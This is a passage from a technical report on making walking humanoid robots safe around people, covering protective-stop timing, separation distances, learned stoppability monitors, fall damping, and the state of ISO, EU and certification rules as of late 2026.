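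The reported worst case is about 1.1 seconds. This matches the sum of the longest times, 1.12 seconds, if the wireless link never takes more than the 39 milliseconds measured. But the watchdog allows a delay of 192 milliseconds before it reacts, and a safety calculation has to assume that such a delay will happen at the worst moment, which raises the sum to 1.27 seconds.

The response time determines how far the light curtain has to be from the robot. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

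S = KT + C,

where K is the speed of an approaching person, 1.6 metres per second for walking, and T is the total response time. C allows for a hand reaching through the curtain before the curtain detects it. In millimetres, it is 8(d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects.

The following distances do not come from the study, but apply this formula to its timings. For a curtain that detects objects of 14 millimetres, C is zero:

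- With a response time of 1.12 seconds, S = 1.6 × 1.12 = 1.79 metres.
- With a response time of 1.27 seconds, S = 1.6 × 1.27 = 2.03 metres.

A coarser curtain that detects objects of 30 millimetres would add another 13 centimetres.

Both distances are large for a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. If the curtain stood along a long side, no point in the workspace would be far enough away. If it stood along a short side, the robot would have to stay in the farthest metre or so. For the robot to use the whole workspace, the factory has to give up about 2 metres of floor between the curtain and the nearest place the robot can reach.

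The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. If it approached at 0.5 metres per second until the last moment, it and the person would close the gap at 2.1 metres per second, and the required distance would grow to 2.67 metres. Ding and colleagues limit this effect by restricting the robot's speed and the points it walks between.

Most of the distance comes from the robot's stopping time. If the G1 always stopped in 0.3 seconds, the curtain could be 1.12 metres closer, but the designer has to plan for a stop command that arrives in the middle of a step. The longest stopping time also depends on the walking controller, so a software update could make the curtain's position wrong.

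### Twelve stops without a fall

Ding and colleagues tested communication failures by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the wired connection behind it and stopping the PLC. They ran each test three times while the G1 was moving. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

That is a clear improvement on the early version of Digit that fell when it lost contact with its safety controller. It shows that a humanoid can use its existing walking controller to stand still when it loses the connection.

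The watchdog limit, the longest processing time and the longest stop add up to 1.21 seconds, but the slowest trial took 1.3. The difference is small, and the study describes the results as matching its budget. However, the difference suggests that a stop can take longer than the 1 second in the table. If so, even the distance of 2.03 metres is too short.

Twelve successes also provide little evidence of reliability. If the robot falls in a fraction p of stops, the probability of 12 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹². This drops to 5% when

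p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

The trials therefore show only, at 95% confidence, that the robot falls in fewer than about 22% of stops. This bound is not in the study and assumes the trials were independent and typical of the stops the robot would make at work.

Suppose the robot makes one safety stop per eight-hour shift. To keep dangerous failures below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of PL d, it may fall at most once in 125,000 stops. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 375,000 stops without a fall.

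Ding and colleagues have planned 20 to 30 trials for each of several other situations, including a person breaking the light curtain while the robot walks or picks up the cube. Thirty successes in one situation would lower the bound there to about 10%. Engineers can use trials like these to find serious faults and measure stopping times, but no practical number of trials will show that the robot meets PL d. To show that, they would need to know something about how the walking controller works and fails.

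### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

One way to reduce failed stops is to keep the robot out of states from which it cannot stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a method for doing this. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, includes three people who also worked on the Siemens cell.

PRISM's fallback is a controller that brings a G1 to an upright stance with both feet on the ground and its arms in a default position. PRISM trains a neural network to estimate the probability that this fallback would succeed from the robot's current state, without a fall, a collision or a joint reaching its limit. The network therefore approximates the recoverable set. If the estimate is too low, the robot should stop immediately instead of waiting for somebody to press the stop button.

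To produce the training data, the team records the robot's state at many moments during a task, copies each state into a simulator, runs the fallback from there and notes whether it succeeds. The team uses a simulator because a real robot could not easily return to thousands of awkward mid-task positions, and failed attempts would damage it.

Most states during a task are easy to stop from, so labelling states at random wastes simulation time. PRISM trains a first network on three runs of the task, finds the situations in which it makes its worst errors, and takes more samples from similar moments in the next three runs. After 17 such rounds, with 7,339 labelled states from 54 runs, the network recognised 87.9% of the unsafe states and 94.3% of the safe ones. Sampling the same number of runs evenly took 12,564 labelled states and gave 89.2% and 94.8%. PRISM therefore needed about 40% fewer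 labelled states but was slightly less accurate.

The designer can make the monitor stricter, but it then raises more false alarms. In a separate simulated test, the team compared several settings.

| Setting | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Medium | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Lenient | 81.5% | 98.9% |

At the strict setting, the monitor would reject 38% of the states from which the robot could have stopped safely, and the robot would get little work done.

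The team also tested the monitor on five new runs of a real G1. It recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70% of the safe ones. The team replayed the robot's recorded states in the simulator and ran the fallback only there. The test therefore shows that the monitor can handle real sensor data, but not that its predictions match how a real stop would end.

The accuracy figures are also weaker evidence about falling than they seem, because in most of this task's unsafe states the robot's legs stood still and its arms would have hit something on the way to the default position. The fallback moves the arms without any information about the surroundings. Tipping mattered more when the team increased the simulated floor friction beyond the training range. The feet then gripped too well during the abrupt stop, and the monitor recognised only 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%.

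Another weakness is that PRISM's monitor checks the current state, whereas the Simplex switching rule checks the next one so that the fallback takes over while it can still succeed. If the monitor reacts only after the robot has entered an unsafe state, the fallback will probably fail. A more cautious threshold helps, and Sun and colleagues also suggest adding a recovery controller to first return the robot to a state from which it can stop. They have not yet connected the monitor to the logic that would trigger a stop.

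They nevertheless argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states meets the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2. IEC 61508 grades safety functions needed no more than once a year by their probability of failure per demand, and this figure fits the SIL 2 band for those functions. A monitor on a walking robot works continuously, so its SIL 2 limit is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If the robot entered an unsafe state once an hour and the monitor missed 0.6% of these states, it would miss 0.006 per hour, about 6,000 times the limit.

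Ding and colleagues are more cautious about the same monitor, PRISM, and say that it does not by itself provide a certifiable failure rate. They are right, because although PRISM may well prevent some falls, it adds a second neural network to a safety function that already depends on one.

### Braking the joints during a fall

If the robot is going to fall anyway, its motors can slow the fall. Synapticon does this with an active short circuit, in which each drive connects its motor's windings together. As the joint turns, the rotor's magnets induce a current in the windings that resists the motion.

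At low speeds, the braking torque is roughly proportional to speed and is zero at standstill. Suppose a knee carries a load of 50 newton-metres and the short circuit provides 50 newton-metres of braking for every radian per second. The knee then sinks at 1 radian per second and takes about 1.6 seconds to bend through a right angle. If safe torque off were used instead, the knee would fold much faster.

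A brake can only resist motion, so it cannot push the robot back upright. Synapticon claims on its website, where it presents its white paper *Advanced Functional Safety for Humanoid Robots*, that damping keeps the robot upright. The company's product description instead describes a gradual collapse, which is what damping can physically achieve.

Synapticon calls the complete manoeuvre "Safe Guided Falling". The safety controller works out the robot's pose and leaves some joints stiff and others yielding, so that the robot collapses away from people. This could work for a robot standing still, but a walking robot already has momentum, and brakes alone cannot reverse it. Synapticon doesn't give impact forces or say how often the robot falls in the intended direction.

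According to Synapticon, the function is certified to PL e and SIL 3. An engineer can calculate how often a drive would fail to short its windings on command. Designing the function takes more care than designing safe torque off, because three transistors have to switch on and stay on, which requires a little power. But the PL e grade does not measure how likely the robot is to land on somebody, which depends on the robot's pose, its speed and where people are standing.

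Some legged robots already use damping as their emergency response. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*, the button on the back of its robot switches all joints to high damping, after which the robot may settle to the floor. The company tells users to press the button only in real emergencies, because unnecessary use can add risk.

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent evidence on how much damping helps. It compares a neural network trained to make a G1 fall with less damage against simpler responses, including damping, in more than 5,000 simulated falls. The damping used ordinary motor control instead of a short circuit, but the effect on the joints should be similar.

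| Response to a fall | Average peak contact force | Contact with the head, hands or other fragile parts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking controller | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 82% |
| Damp all joints | 3,138 N | 56% |
| Use the trained falling controller | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

Damping reduced the peak force by 22% compared with leaving the walking controller running, but it did no better than holding a standing pose. On a real G1, the trained controller lowered the peak impulse by 22% compared with damping, from 367 to 286 newton-seconds. In simulation, it lowered the impulse by 18%.

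The falling controller takes over when a second, smaller network predicts that a fall is unavoidable, on average 0.41 seconds before the robot hits the ground. This network raised a false alarm in 0.06% of stable states. At 50 checks per second, evenly spread errors would cause a false alarm every 33 seconds. The errors are probably concentrated in difficult moments, because the simulated robot was constantly disturbed, and the team saw no false alarms when it pushed the real robot. The rate still matters a good deal, because each false alarm makes a stable robot drop to the ground.

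All of this protects the robot. During training, Meng and colleagues penalised forces on the head and hands up to 2,000 times as heavily as forces on the torso, and the simulation included no people. Falling in a way that protects the robot may even increase the danger to bystanders. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot learned to brace itself with its arms and spread its legs, which would also let it hit people over a wider area.

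Other researchers have tried to control the direction of a fall. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) says that such methods work in the scenarios they were made for, but typically rely on hand-written strategies or simplified models. A trained falling controller is more flexible, but it has no certifiable failure rate, for the same reasons that apply to the walking controller it replaces.

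### Keeping people out of the fall zone

A more conservative designer can assume that the robot will fall and keep everybody out of its reach. Prather and Keller describe a zone whose radius equals the robot's height, with its shape adjusted for the robot's direction and speed. They offer this as an illustration, not a requirement. When somebody approaches, the robot could also plant both feet and adopt a pose that would make it fall away from the person.

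Synapticon adds the size of the fall zone to the usual separation distance. That distance already includes how far the person walks, how far the robot reaches and how far it travels while stopping, with allowances for the sensor and for errors in the measured positions of the person and robot. Synapticon summarises the new term as "height × velocity", but this cannot be the actual formula because a height times a velocity is not a length. In Machine Design, Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics suggests also accounting for floor friction and the height of the robot's centre of gravity.

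For the Siemens cell, adding the G1's height of about 1.3 metres to the 2.03 metres calculated above gives 3.3 metres, which is more than the length of the cell. An outstretched arm or a box in the robot's hands would increase the distance further.

The advantage is that the designer no longer has to trust the balance controller. If nobody can reach the fall zone before the robot has landed, cutting the power is safe again. The designer can then use contactors, and engineers can calculate the PFHD of the whole safety function by the usual methods. The barriers around today's Digit robots serve much the same purpose. A fall would still damage the robot, so the factory would want to try a controlled stop first and cut the power only if that failed.

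Without barriers, the zone has to move with the robot, and the safety function depends on sensors that can detect people several metres away in every direction. These sensors can have a certified failure rate, but the PFHD does not count cases where a sensor misses a person while working normally. A busy factory may also have too little space, since a zone with a radius of 3.3 metres requires 34 square metres free of people for each robot.

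### Sitting or kneeling before the power goes off

Manufacturers already avoid switching off a robot that is standing freely. UBTECH's *Shutdown Procedure* tells the operator to fix the robot to a stand and lift it before pressing the emergency stop. AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* allows the X2 robot to sit on a stool 35 to 40 centimetres high instead of being held by a gantry.

A robot that sits securely is fail-passive, like the packing arm, because its weight rests on a broad base and it has little height left to fall. If a humanoid sat or knelt after every protective stop, the safety controller could then cut the power with ordinary contactors. That would be a true category 1 stop. Digit 5 can respond to people by squatting or sitting, which may be a step in this direction, although a squatting robot may still need power to balance.

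Kneeling takes too long to be the first response to an approaching person. If it takes three seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 4.8 metres before the robot is down. The robot therefore has to stop walking first and then kneel, and it needs its balance controller for both.

Kneeling would at least require the controller for less time. Suppose an operator takes ten minutes to reset the robot after a stop, and kneeling takes three seconds. A standing robot would have to balance for 600 seconds, and a kneeling one for only three. If the controller were equally likely to fail in any second, kneeling would reduce the risk of a fall during the wait by a factor of 200. The real benefit would be smaller, because lowering the body is harder than standing still.

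The seated position can have a certifiable failure rate, since the remaining safety function only has to keep the power off. The descent cannot yet, but it is probably the easiest of these movements to certify. It always starts with both feet on the ground and follows the same slow path, so engineers could write a conventional controller for it, run it on safety-rated hardware and test it from a limited range of starting positions. Getting a walking robot to stand still before the descent would still be harder.

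## What has been certified so far, and under which rules

As of December 2026, no published safety standard covers industrial robots that have to balance. Certifiers do grade the chips, drives and sensors inside these robots, and they have certified complete arms on fixed bases. A slow kneeling motion may be the easiest part of a humanoid's protective stop to certify. The rules for a learned controller depend on whether it only moves the robot or also carries out a safety function.

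### Standards for robots

Part 1 of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation, including the gripper, the workpieces and the surrounding cell. The 2025 edition states its functional safety requirements more explicitly than the 2011 edition did. It also divides robots into two classes by mass, force and speed, sets separate functional safety requirements for each class, and incorporates the guidance on contact with people from ISO/TS 15066. The usual target for an ordinary industrial arm is still PL d with a structure that tolerates any single fault.

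These grades apply only to the functions that protect people, so the packing arm's network can remain uncertified. A network that decided whether a person was close enough that the arm should stop would be part of a safety function and would have to reach the required Performance Level.

Existing standards do not fully cover walking robots. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots with actively controlled stability, that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial sites. ISO has also excluded balancing robots from ISO 26058-1, a planned standard for other industrial mobile robots.

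A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. It will apply to robots with any number of legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It will not cover homes, shops, or robots whose speed and direction depend entirely on a remote operator. A second part, on installing these robots, will follow.

By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting on a committee draft, with a wider vote and final approval still to come. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) gives an outer limit of four years.

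ISO's summary of the draft does not mention neural networks, but the committee will probably have to deal with them. A humanoid's walking network often keeps the robot upright and also carries out its protective stop, so a designer cannot leave such a network uncertified behind the safety logic, as was done at the packing bench. The protective stop is also the part of the Siemens cell that Ding and colleagues could not grade.

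China is planning its own rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the industry ministry has drafted a plan to write these standards by 2028. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the ministry announced a consultation on proposals to write several mandatory national standards, including one for humanoids' electrical safety and one for their mechanical safety. Manufacturers cannot yet certify anything against the mandatory standards because they are still only proposed.

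### Guidance on AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. IBF Solutions, which advises machine makers on European safety law, describes the report as the first basis for developing and controlling safety functions that use AI.

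Each use of AI gets a level. A network that makes decisions within a safety function is at level A1. A network outside the safety functions is at level C if it can affect them indirectly, and at level D if the designer has separated it well enough to rule that out. The packing arm's network is probably at level C because, although it cannot change the supervisor's limits, its bad commands affect how often the supervisor has to intervene.

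The technical report also sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop it under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that fill the gaps.
- **Class III:** engineers cannot identify adequate methods.

The small navigation network that Corsi and colleagues checked with a verification program might qualify for Class II. A vision-language-action model with billions of weights would probably be in Class III, so designers would have no accepted way to use it inside a safety function.

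ISO technical reports such as TR 5469 contain guidance, not requirements, so no product can strictly conform to them. NVIDIA (2026) still lists TR 5469 beside IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 among the "rigorous standards" that Digit's safety software should meet. An inspector can check whether a development team followed the guidance, but that is a weaker check than one against a requirement with a pass mark.

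Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements. NVIDIA, which leads the group writing it, still called it "upcoming" in June 2026. Until it is published, a company that wants a certified neural network in a safety function has to negotiate with its certifier, case by case, what evidence is required.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

A new European Union law replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 from 20 January 2027, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers. Manufacturers must meet the law's health and safety requirements but may choose whether to follow the ISO standards.

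The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines a safety component as a part, which may be software, that fulfils a safety function, is sold separately and is not necessary for the machine to work. The packing arm's network does not qualify, because the arm cannot work without it and nobody intends it to protect anyone. A separately sold program that detects people and stops the arm would qualify.

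This difference affects who has to assess the product. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves and then attach the CE marking, their own declaration of conformity. An arm with an uncertified network behind conventional safety logic can normally follow this route. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories need an independent assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Another is machines with such systems built in, though the independent assessor only has to examine those systems.

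Some legal requirements still apply to a learned controller outside the safety functions. If its behaviour counts as self-evolving, the control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A supervision layer can enforce the movement space with a fixed boundary. The defined task is harder to enforce, because a robot can toss a bottle into the wrong crate while staying within its position and speed limits.

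The law on later changes also favours separation. A factory that modifies a machine in a way its manufacturer did not plan can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. This happens if the change creates or increases a risk and requires either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or new measures to keep the machine stable. Retraining the packing arm's network normally requires neither, since the old limits still protect the worker. Retraining a humanoid's walking network might well require new stability measures.

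### What counts as "self-evolving"

The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network whose weights are frozen before sale. A network trained to detect people, for example, learns its behaviour from data, but if its weights are frozen, that behaviour does not evolve after the sale. This question matters for almost every learned safety function.

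Cristal Standards (2025) argues that the term covers both learning in service and behaviour learned only during training. On this reading, the frozen detector needs an independent assessment. The narrower reading would cover only systems that continue to learn, so the detector would be exempt.

IBF Solutions quotes a passage that requires manufacturers to consider hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale "as an intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour. This wording gives some support to the narrower reading, because a frozen network's behaviour is not intended to evolve after the sale.

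The purpose of the rule, however, seems to apply to frozen networks too. One ground for requiring independent assessment is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for a new technology. Freezing a network does not remove this uncertainty, because a frozen network is just as hard to test.

Even under the narrow reading, a frozen people detector sold separately would need outside assessment. Such devices are on another list, whose manufacturers may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards (those the EU has officially recognised) that cover all the relevant requirements, and no such standard covers a neural people detector. This requirement may not apply to a robot maker that builds the detector into its own robot, because it does not sell the detector separately. The dispute therefore matters most for a robot like Digit 5, whose maker is developing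 its own people detection. A cautious manufacturer would seek an independent assessment under either reading.

### The 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally applied its strict "high-risk" rules directly to AI safety components in machinery. In July 2026 the EU stopped applying those rules directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

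The new requirements will cover high-risk AI systems that act as safety components or are themselves machinery. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, record keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. Those rules do not set a maximum rate at which a detector may miss people, so somebody will still have to decide what performance is good enough. An ordinary learned controller behind certified safety logic will probably remain outside most of the new requirements.

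According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European workplace safety rules, a manufacturer should no longer need two assessments, one of an AI component under the AI Act and one of the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) presents trade unions' objections that machinery will have no equivalent AI rules until 2028 and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the old ones. It describes a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

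Their concern about the content is reasonable, but the delay is less of a loss than it appears. The same amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028. Machinery will fall behind those products only if the Commission misses its deadline, or if the European Parliament or the member states' governments reject the Commission's text. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to demonstrate conformity.

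### Chips, drives and sensors

Certifiers have worked with parts the longest, because a part has a fixed specification and its manufacturer can test it without knowing what the robot will do.

It is less clear whether NVIDIA's IGX Thor has been certified. NVIDIA's technical introduction to the platform describes the operating software, Halos Core, as "certified to automotive safety standards". The launch announcement makes a weaker claim, referring to an inspection of the Thor chip and Halos Core by TÜV SÜD under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles.

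For robots, the announcement says only that TÜV Rheinland "is inspecting" IGX Thor, Halos OS and a sensor interface for "certification readiness", so the robot platform was not yet certified in June 2026. The technical introduction mentions outside assessments that "confirm compliance across both domains", meaning vehicles and robots. The context suggests these assessments cover shared development processes and tools. They are useful evidence against systematic faults, but they do not certify the finished module for use in a robot.

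| Part | Who assessed it | Result | What the robot builder still has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments' F28P65x microcontroller | described in the company's own safety manual | development process for SIL 3, hardware for SIL 2 | the surrounding circuit, the software and the complete function |
| NVIDIA's IGX Thor | TÜV Rheinland, still inspecting in June 2026 | "SIL 3 capable", in NVIDIA's words | everything outside the module, once its assessment is finished |
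| Texas Instruments' design for safe torque off | TÜV SÜD | a concept "capable to support" SIL 3 and PL e | the self-tests, the microcontroller that runs them and the finished drive |
| Hardware of Synapticon's STA1 safety controller | TÜV Rheinland | SIL 3 and PL e | the robot's own safety functions |
| Sonair's ultrasonic sensor | exida | PL d and SIL 2 | suitable clothing, speeds and distances at the site |

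None of these assessments covers a learned controller, and neither does the certificate for Synapticon's "Safe Guided Falling". The highest grades in the table went to the parts that have to do the least interpretation. A drive rated PL e only has to remove torque, while the sensor rated PL d has to detect people in different clothes.

### Fixed arms

A certificate for a complete arm covers more than a certificate for a drive, because the assessor examines how the encoders, safety controller and drives work together. For example, TÜV NORD has certified Universal Robots' e-Series arms to ISO 10218-1 and their safety functions to PL d with Category 3. These functions monitor the arm whether its commands come from a conventional program or a neural network, so an arm run by a learned controller can already have certified protection.

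The buyer still has to assess the installation under Part 2 of ISO 10218. A certified arm can limit the force of its gripper, but the certificate cannot cover the danger from a knife that a customer puts in the gripper.

In February 2026, Mantis Robotics announced a certificate for a much faster arm, the MR-1. According to D2P Magazine, SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS, certified it to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm carries up to 5 kilograms, reaches 90 centimetres and moves at up to 10 metres per second. Mantis says it has 47 safety functions, all at PL d, compared with 17 in the most common robots of this kind.

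At that speed, the arm has to detect people before it touches them. A 5-kilogram load moving at 10 metres per second alone has 250 joules of kinetic energy, more than 900 times the limit that Römer and colleagues set for an impact with a free hand. The MR-1 therefore monitors its surroundings with built-in distance sensing and slows down or changes its behaviour when something approaches.

Mantis attributes the combination of speed and safety to "Physical AI", but does not say in its announcement that a neural network carries out a safety function. The company calls its detection "range-based", which suggests that it measures distances and reacts to any object, much like a laser scanner. If a network interprets those measurements, the certificate would be an important precedent for AI inside a safety function. From the published information, it is safer to treat the MR-1 as an arm with certified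 detection and an AI system whose role in that detection is unknown.

The press coverage also makes the certificate sound broader than it is. D2P Magazine describes ISO 10218-1 as including installation, and Werner's *Safety Certification for Fenceless, High-Speed Industrial Robot* describes it as covering integration, but both subjects belong mainly to ISO 10218-2. Both articles repeat the company's figures, and neither specifies which edition SGS Fimko used.

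The installer of a "fenceless" robot still has to calculate a separation distance between it and people. The MR-1 stands on a fixed base, so SGS Fimko did not have to assess what happens when a robot loses its balance. That limits what the certificate shows about humanoids, although Mantis calls it a foundation for safe ones and its sensing might work on them.

### Humanoids

In November 2025, Agility Robotics announced that Digit had passed a safety inspection at a customer's e-commerce warehouse. Agility's *Beyond the Hype* describes an on-site evaluation by a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, a private laboratory that the US workplace safety agency OSHA recognises as competent to test products. Agility overstates the result when it calls Digit "regulatory-approved", because OSHA does not approve products.

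The inspectors looked for mechanical hazards, electric shock and dangerous interactions with people. Agility says the evaluation allowed it to give Digit a new task, recycling plastic bins. The announcement does not name the laboratory or give a Performance Level.

Agility acknowledges that these evaluations are specific to one site. A field evaluation covers equipment as the inspectors find it, so the next warehouse needs its own. A product certification covers every unit of a model and normally includes factory checks. Passing a field evaluation is still useful evidence, because outside inspectors examined a humanoid doing commercial work and accepted the installation. But the company's deployed robots all work behind barriers, so the result provides little evidence about their safety beside people.

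Agility Robotics' product page, *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work*, also says the company built Digit "to comply with" six standards, including ISO 13849 and ISO 10218. This is the manufacturer's own statement, and the page does not link it to certificates. Full compliance with ISO 10218 would not show that Digit can stop without falling, because that standard does not address a moving robot's stability. The company's PL d rating for its safety PLC's functions does not cover balance either.

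AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, has certification that appears broader. According to China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026), TÜV Rheinland presented certificates for the company's A3 Ultra humanoid at the IFA trade fair in Berlin in September 2026. The certificates cover electrical, mechanical and functional safety, as well as European rules for radio equipment.

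The article does not name the functional safety standard, the level or the functions that TÜV Rheinland assessed. An assessor could certify that an emergency stop circuit cuts power to the motors without establishing that the robot is safe when it then falls. The published description gives no reason to think that the A3 Ultra is allowed to work among people without barriers. The certificate does show that AgiBot submitted at least some of the robot's safety system to outside assessment. In Semiconductor Engineering, Adam White of Infineon says that Asian robot makers are "not waiting for functional safety", and AgiBot seems to be at least a partial exception.

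Digit 5 is the clearest attempt to get that permission, but most of the approval process is still ahead. *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, November 2026) described cooperative safety as "a development objective". The logistics company GXO will start using the current Digit model at two more sites in early 2027 and will switch to Digit 5 when it becomes commercially available. Agility reports more than $300 million in Digit 5 orders, subject to conditions that include the robot's features and specifications.

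Digit 5 needs an assessment of its people detection, safety controller and ability to stop or sit down before it can work without barriers. Agility plans an inspection by NVIDIA's laboratory, followed by certification by an independent body. If Agility and ISO keep to their schedules, general sales will begin at the end of 2027, about half a year before ISO publishes its standard for balancing robots. The lack of a published standard does not prohibit a sale. Agility could present its own risk assessment and certify individual functions to ISO 13849, but Agility and its certifier would have to agree on how to judge stability.

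No humanoid appears to have a certificate for working near people without barriers. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports that manufacturers expect their robots to work without barriers within 18 months, although the safety standards are far from ready. Christa's (2026) interview with the safety expert Jens Müller makes much the same point in its title, *Wir haben die Roboter, aber noch nicht alle Spielregeln* ("We have the robots, but not yet all the rules").

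### NVIDIA's inspection lab

Agility's certification process starts at the NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which inspects products that use NVIDIA's safety platform. More than 40 companies have joined the lab, including Boston Dynamics, Synapticon and several chipmakers.

A robot maker asks NVIDIA's lab to check whether its product correctly integrates the platform's requirements for functional safety, AI safety and cybersecurity. The lab's experts compare the product with parts of the platform that have already passed an assessment, then issue an inspection report and an inspection certificate. The robot maker takes these to a certification body such as TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions or exida, which decides whether to certify the complete system.

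An NVIDIA certificate therefore does not mean the robot is certified. The lab could confirm that Digit 5's people detection uses IGX Thor and its error reporting as intended. The certification body would still have to judge the robot's complete safety functions, including whether Digit reaches a safe state after detecting a person.

NVIDIA inspects products built on its own platform, which creates a possible conflict of interest. It earns money when robot makers choose IGX Thor, and a reputation for easy approval would help sales. NVIDIA also leads the group writing TS 22440, which assessors may later use to judge these products. Companies often help write their own industry's standards because they have the expertise, but here one company would influence the rules, the platform and the first inspection.

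The lab has some outside oversight from ANAB, the accreditation board of the American National Standards Institute, which accredited it under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. Laurie Locascio, the institute's president, says in NVIDIA's announcement that the accreditation confirms the lab's competence and impartiality. The standard allows companies to inspect items they help design or supply if they keep the inspection work separate, but it reserves its most independent category for bodies without such ties. The announcement does not state the lab's category.

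Accreditation also covers the lab's staff and procedures rather than its verdict on a particular robot. The final certificate is a stronger safeguard because the certification body issues it in its own name and has no platform to sell. Its value depends on how much of NVIDIA's work the body repeats. NVIDIA promises large savings in time and cost because robot makers need not reassess the platform from scratch, and much of that saving comes from not repeating checks.

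Reusing an assessment is sensible when the original was thorough, because a robot maker would learn little by analysing the same chip again. NVIDIA's engineers can readily notice that a customer has connected a safety signal incorrectly, but they are less able to find a mistake in their own assumptions, such as an error that the chip's tests cannot detect. Such a mistake would reach every robot built on the platform, however carefully the lab inspected each one. TÜV Rheinland's independent assessment of IGX Thor, which was under way in June 2026, therefore matters more than any single certificate from the lab.
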